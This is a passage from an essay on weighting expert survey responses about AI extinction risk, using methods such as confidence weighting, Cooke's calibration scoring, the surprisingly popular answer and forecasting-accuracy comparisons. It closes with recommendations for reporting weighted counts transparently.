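The simplest method is a cut-off, which counts only people above some level of engagement. It assumes that people just below the line have nothing to add, and the result can depend heavily on where the line is. Suppose that 20 of the 65 researchers with unexamined opinions have read one popular article about AI risk, and 8 of those 20 are worried. If the analyst requires real study, 67% of those counted are worried. If one article is enough, the figure is 18 out of 35, or 51%.

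With real data, the choice of weights may matter much less. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, counting only people who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines would probably raise the share who gave extinction at least a 10% chance by no more than three percentage points. But it would nearly double the median, so someone could make weighting look important or unimportant by choosing which statistic to report.

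### Self-rated confidence

The Clark Center's US Economic Experts Panel, based at the University of Chicago, regularly polls economists on policy. Panellists rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 10, and the center publishes the results with and without weighting by confidence.

One of the panellists, Chad Syverson, agreed with a confidence of 6 that cutting the regulatory barriers to a stock market listing would substantially increase the share of firms that are publicly traded. He also agreed that a lack of transparency about unlisted firms' finances substantially hinders the allocation of capital, but with a confidence of only 3, and he commented that he "would defer strongly to my accounting colleagues here". His Clark Center page shows that the median panellist was uncertain about that second statement, with a confidence of 5. In a panel of Syverson and one person who gave that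 median response, agreement would be 50% unweighted and 38% (3 out of 8) when weighted by confidence.

This is the most sensible kind of weighting, because Syverson knows which questions are outside his field and says so for each one, which a general measure of expertise could not show. It works only if people can judge the limits of their own knowledge.

Weighting answers by confidence often doesn't correct a wrong majority. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most wrongly said yes, presumably because it is a large and famous city. Those who said no probably knew that the capital is Harrisburg, but they were only about as confident as the majority, so the wrong answer still won after weighting.

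AI researchers could easily show the same pattern, or a worse one. Sam, who dismissed the arguments over lunch, may be very confident, while Una, who studied them for months and can't decide, would rate her confidence low. Suppose the 15 researchers who studied the arguments have an average confidence of 5, because they have seen how complicated the question is, and the other 65 have an average of 6. The confidence-weighted share of worried researchers is then 43%, slightly below the unweighted 44%. Weighting by confidence and weighting by engagement can therefore move the number in opposite directions.

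### Accuracy on test questions

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked on nuclear safety, developed a method that weights experts by how well they answer calibration questions, rather than by what they think of themselves. Experts answer the client's questions along with calibration questions from the same field, whose answers the organisers know or soon will.

For each quantity, experts usually give a low, a middle and a high value, chosen so that the truth should fall below the low one 5% of the time, below the middle one half the time and above the high one 5% of the time. With 20 calibration questions, a well-calibrated expert should see about one true value below her range, nine in the lower half, nine in the upper half and one above. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. A second score is higher for narrower ranges,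 because very wide ranges rarely miss the true value. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, but organisers usually give no weight to anyone whose calibration score falls below a minimum.

The calibration score drops steeply as an expert's calibration worsens. If the true values for 20 questions fall 2, 8, 8 and 2 across an expert's four intervals, the expert scores about 0.6. If the expert's ranges are much too narrow, so that the true values fall 5, 5, 5 and 5, the score is about 0.0001. A few people may therefore decide the result.

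Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) report that weighting experts by performance improved predictions by 43% compared with a plain average of the experts' middle values. But combining the experts' whole ranges with equal weights improved them by 29%, so about two thirds of the gain came from asking experts how uncertain they were, and the rest from weighting them.

Colson and Cooke found in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of 33 professional studies. That comparison used the same questions to set the performance weights and to test them, which favors those weights. When they set the weights on some of the calibration questions and tested them on the rest, the advantage shrank.

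Good calibration questions are hard to find for extinction. *Expert Elicitation* points out that people turn to expert judgment when they have no data on the question itself, so calibration questions have to stand in for it. A volcanologist can be tested on past eruptions, which resemble the next one, but it is much less clear what would resemble the loss of human control over AI. When human-level AI will arrive is an easier question, but Sarma and colleagues note that even those forecasts lack a stock of resolved predictions to calibrate against.

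### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec and colleagues proposed a rule that needs no test questions. They ask people for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then choose the answer that is more popular than predicted.

They explain it with two possible worlds. Suppose that 60% of people would say Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania if it isn't, and 90% would say so if it is. People know roughly how opinions would divide in each world, but not which world they live in, so on average they predict that between 60% and 90% will say yes. Philadelphia isn't the capital, so 60% say yes. That makes "yes" less popular than predicted and "no" more popular, so the rule correctly picks "no". The few people who know about Harrisburg have most of the influence here. They expect to be outnumbered, so they predict low support for their own answer, which helps it exceed the average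 prediction.

Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the rule made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 questions where people also rated their confidence, it made 24% fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals and 14% for general knowledge.

The art prices come closest to the AI case. Experts judging an unfamiliar painting all rely on knowing that few paintings sell for more than $30,000. For a painting worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of recognising that it was expensive, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time, because the vote counted the same background knowledge once for every voter. If AI researchers all rely on the fact that past predictions of doom were wrong, a majority vote will count that fact thousands of times. The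 rule corrects for this by letting a minority win, and about a quarter of the votes was enough for the paintings.

The rule doesn't produce a percentage, so it can't replace the weighted share. It also assumes that people mispredict their colleagues because some people have information that others lack. Michael and colleagues asked language researchers to predict each other's answers. The researchers expected nearly half to believe that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem, but under a fifth did. The doubters were therefore right according to the rule. But the belief may have seemed common only because the people who held it were famous and talked about it a lot.

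The same would happen with AI risk. Among the 80 researchers with a view in the invented group, 44% are worried. If the 80 predict on average that 30% of their colleagues are worried, the rule picks "worried", and if they predict 55%, it picks "not worried". A few months of press coverage could move predictions that far without anyone learning anything about the danger. Prelec and colleagues also warn that people can cheat on controversial topics by predicting fewer votes than they really expect for the answer they want to win.

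### Estimating what everyone would think if they had studied

Political scientists have tried to estimate how people would vote if they all knew a lot about politics. Larry Bartels did this in *Uninformed Votes* (1996) for the six American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992, using surveys in which interviewers had rated how much each respondent knew. He estimated how the chance of voting for each candidate changed with knowledge among voters with similar social and demographic characteristics. He then calculated how each person would have voted with the highest level of knowledge, and added up the results.

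On average, a voter's chance of choosing a given candidate differed by about ten percentage points from this fully informed estimate. Many of the differences cancelled out, but sitting presidents still did almost five points better than they would have with informed voters, and Democrats almost two points better. Bartels later wrote in *The Irrational Electorate* (Wilson Quarterly) that actual choices fell about halfway between informed ones and coin flips.

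Other researchers have applied the method to opinions about policy, and found that an informed public would be more progressive on some issues and more conservative on others. *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*, by Scott Althaus, discusses the idea behind such estimates, that people's real interests are what they would prefer with perfect information. In the strict version, that information includes what they would learn by living through the consequences of each choice. No one could live through extinction, so for AI risk "informed" has to mean something less demanding, such as having read the main arguments on both sides.

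To apply the method to the group of 100, let *s* be the share of worried people among those who studied the arguments (10/15) and *u* the share among those with an unexamined opinion (25/65). Assume that the 20 people without a view would at first split like the 65. Let *f* be the fraction of the gap between *s* and *u* that comes from learning, rather than from who chose to study. If everyone studied, the worried share would be

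[10 + 85(*u* + *f*(*s* − *u*))] / 100.

| Part of the gap due to learning | Projected share who would be worried |
|---|---|
| All of it | 67% |
| Half | 55% |
| A quarter | 49% |
| None | 43% |

If studying the issue reassures people, *f* is negative and the projection falls below 43%. The survey answers alone don't determine *f*, because different histories can produce the same answers.

Bartels's method sets *f* close to 1, at least among people with the same background. When a well-informed voter and a less informed one match in age, income, religion and so on, it treats any remaining difference between them as the effect of information. But people who follow politics closely also differ from others in ways this matching misses, and later analyses that corrected for this often cut the estimated effect to between a quarter and a half of its original size. If AI researchers resembled voters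 in this respect, the projection would be between 49% and 55%. They may not, because being worried is an obvious reason to read about AI risk, and matching researchers by age, subfield and country would leave out worry, the trait that matters most.

The projection also depends on the assumption about the 20 people without a view. If learning had no effect, the projection would be 35% if none of them would worry and 55% if all of them would.

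### Does effort make forecasts more accurate?

The case for engagement weights is strongest if people who put more work into a subject make better predictions about it. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, which made him wonder what the word "expert" meant (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He then collected predictions from 284 professional commentators and advisers for about two decades.

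Tetlock reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that specialists were hardly more accurate about their own region or subject than experts from other fields. Both did better than undergraduates who had read a short briefing, but worse than simple statistical extrapolation. So knowledge helped up to the level an intelligent newspaper reader could reach, but little beyond it. The worst long-range forecasts came from people who explained everything with one big idea and were predicting within their own speciality. If AI risk is similar, there is a good case for giving a researcher who has never considered the question less weight than someone who has read a few serious articles, but a poor one for giving a full-time specialist ten times the weight of that reader.

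Frequent updating does seem to go with accuracy. In *Small Steps to Accuracy* (2020), Pavel Atanasov and colleagues studied a four-year tournament with over 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 geopolitical questions. The most accurate forecasters revised their answers often and by small amounts, while weaker ones made rare, large changes or reaffirmed their first forecasts. Frequent updaters looked up more information, but they also scored higher on tests of knowledge and open-mindedness, so someone who forced herself to update every week might not improve as much as these results suggest. It could still be useful for a survey to include questions about when a researcher last changed her estimate and why, because she may have thought about the risk a great deal without ever changing it.

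Some forecasts about AI itself can now be checked. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people who predicted, around the start of 2025, how far AI would progress by the end of that year. Most found the survey through the newsletter and social media posts of a group called AI Digest. Three quarters thought human-level AI had more than a 10% chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction, so they are a fair stand-in for people who are engaged and worried.

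| Question for the end of 2025 | When they forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard mathematics problems (FrontierMath) | 2%, soon updated to 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Fixing real software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 55%, soon updated to 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Professional cybersecurity puzzles (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
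| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

These forecasts are respectable, and their errors about the technology were mostly underestimates. That counts against the idea that worried people exaggerate everything about AI, though they did overestimate how far the public would come to share their concern.

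The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a less successful forecast by a broader panel of experts in late 2025. The median expert predicted that the best AI system would score 14% on a set of very hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years early. But the set had only 15 problems, as a commenter on the post points out. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and the median forecast for 2026 amounts to about two.

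In the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier tournament, too, specialists underestimated AI progress, though by less than superforecasters did. The institute also reports that specialists made larger errors than superforecasters on green technology. Specialists expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the real figure was 0.01 million. Specialists also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters expected $4.50 and the actual price was $7.50. So specialists may expect quick progress in whatever technology they work on, and may have come closer on AI only because AI did progress quickly.

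The best argument for equal weights comes from the same tournament, where combining many people's forecasts helped far more than choosing the most accurate group would have. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could have been chance.

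### From next year's benchmarks to extinction

One could give the most weight to the researchers who forecast AI progress best, but their opinions about extinction might be no better than other people's.

In the tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with estimates of long-term risk, so weighting by accuracy would have barely changed the group's estimate of extinction risk. Epoch AI similarly found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 had forecast 2025 about as accurately as people who expected it later.

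One reason is that people with opposite views of the long run can expect the same things next year. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who expects human-level AI fairly soon, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is decades away. Someone like Erdil needn't predict slow progress on benchmarks, because he may think they are a poor guide to what AI can do in the world. Even if both forecast next year's scores perfectly, that wouldn't show which of them is right about human-level AI.

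Most short-term questions also reward skill at predicting where an existing trend will be in a few months or years, and forecasters can practise on hundreds of such questions. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. This eight-month lead is impressive, but estimates of extinction risk cover decades and concern an event with no trend to extend.

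Skill can fail to transfer even between questions that look alike. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI forecasters now match the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how a given result would affect the stock market. The argument for extinction depends on a chain of conditional questions. Nobody has shown that people transfer their skill better than those systems did, though they may.

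Questions closer to the dispute would make better tests. In the tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, and specialists gave 9%. If he says so, the result will favour the specialists by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91. Weights based on past accuracy would therefore rise very slowly for a sceptic who is right that an event is unlikely, however good her judgment.

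### How to report a weighted count

None of these methods is good enough to produce a single corrected figure, so a survey team should publish what readers need to calculate their own. Before the survey opens, the team should decide how it will measure engagement and which weights it will use, and lodge both decisions with a public registry. In the group of 100, the choice between a weight of 2 and a weight of 4 decides whether the worried are a majority. If the team chooses afterwards, readers can't tell whether it picked 4 on its merits or because it liked the result. A worried researcher and a sceptic could each propose a weight, and the team could promise to report the results for both.

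The engagement questions should cover what people have read, including critics such as Thorstad, as well as how much they have thought about the risk. It would be wise to put these questions before the extinction question for a random half of respondents and after it for the rest, because someone who has just given a 20% chance of extinction may feel that she must have thought about it a lot.

The main result should be an unweighted table of opinions at each level of engagement. Each percentage needs its denominator next to it, and the report should list how many people the team invited, how many replied, how many saw the question, and how many took a position on it. People who studied the arguments and couldn't decide should have a separate row from people who never considered them. Results for small groups need margins of error, because 10 worried people out of 15 is compatible with anything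 from about 38% to 88% in a larger population of the same kind.

A range of weighted results can follow the raw counts. If the team had registered weights from 1 to 5 for the invented group, it could write: "Of 100 respondents, 35 were worried, 45 were not and 20 had no view. Among the 15 who had studied the arguments, 10 were worried. If their answers count between one and five times as much as the others, the weighted share of worried respondents, among those with a view, is between 44% and 54%." Any projection of what everyone would think after study belongs in a separate paragraph, and the sentence that gives the number should also state the assumption about learning.

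The team should also release the anonymised answers, as Cook's team did with its ratings of climate abstracts. That release let Tol, Powell and Legates apply rules that Cook had rejected, and it let readers see which choice had produced each percentage.
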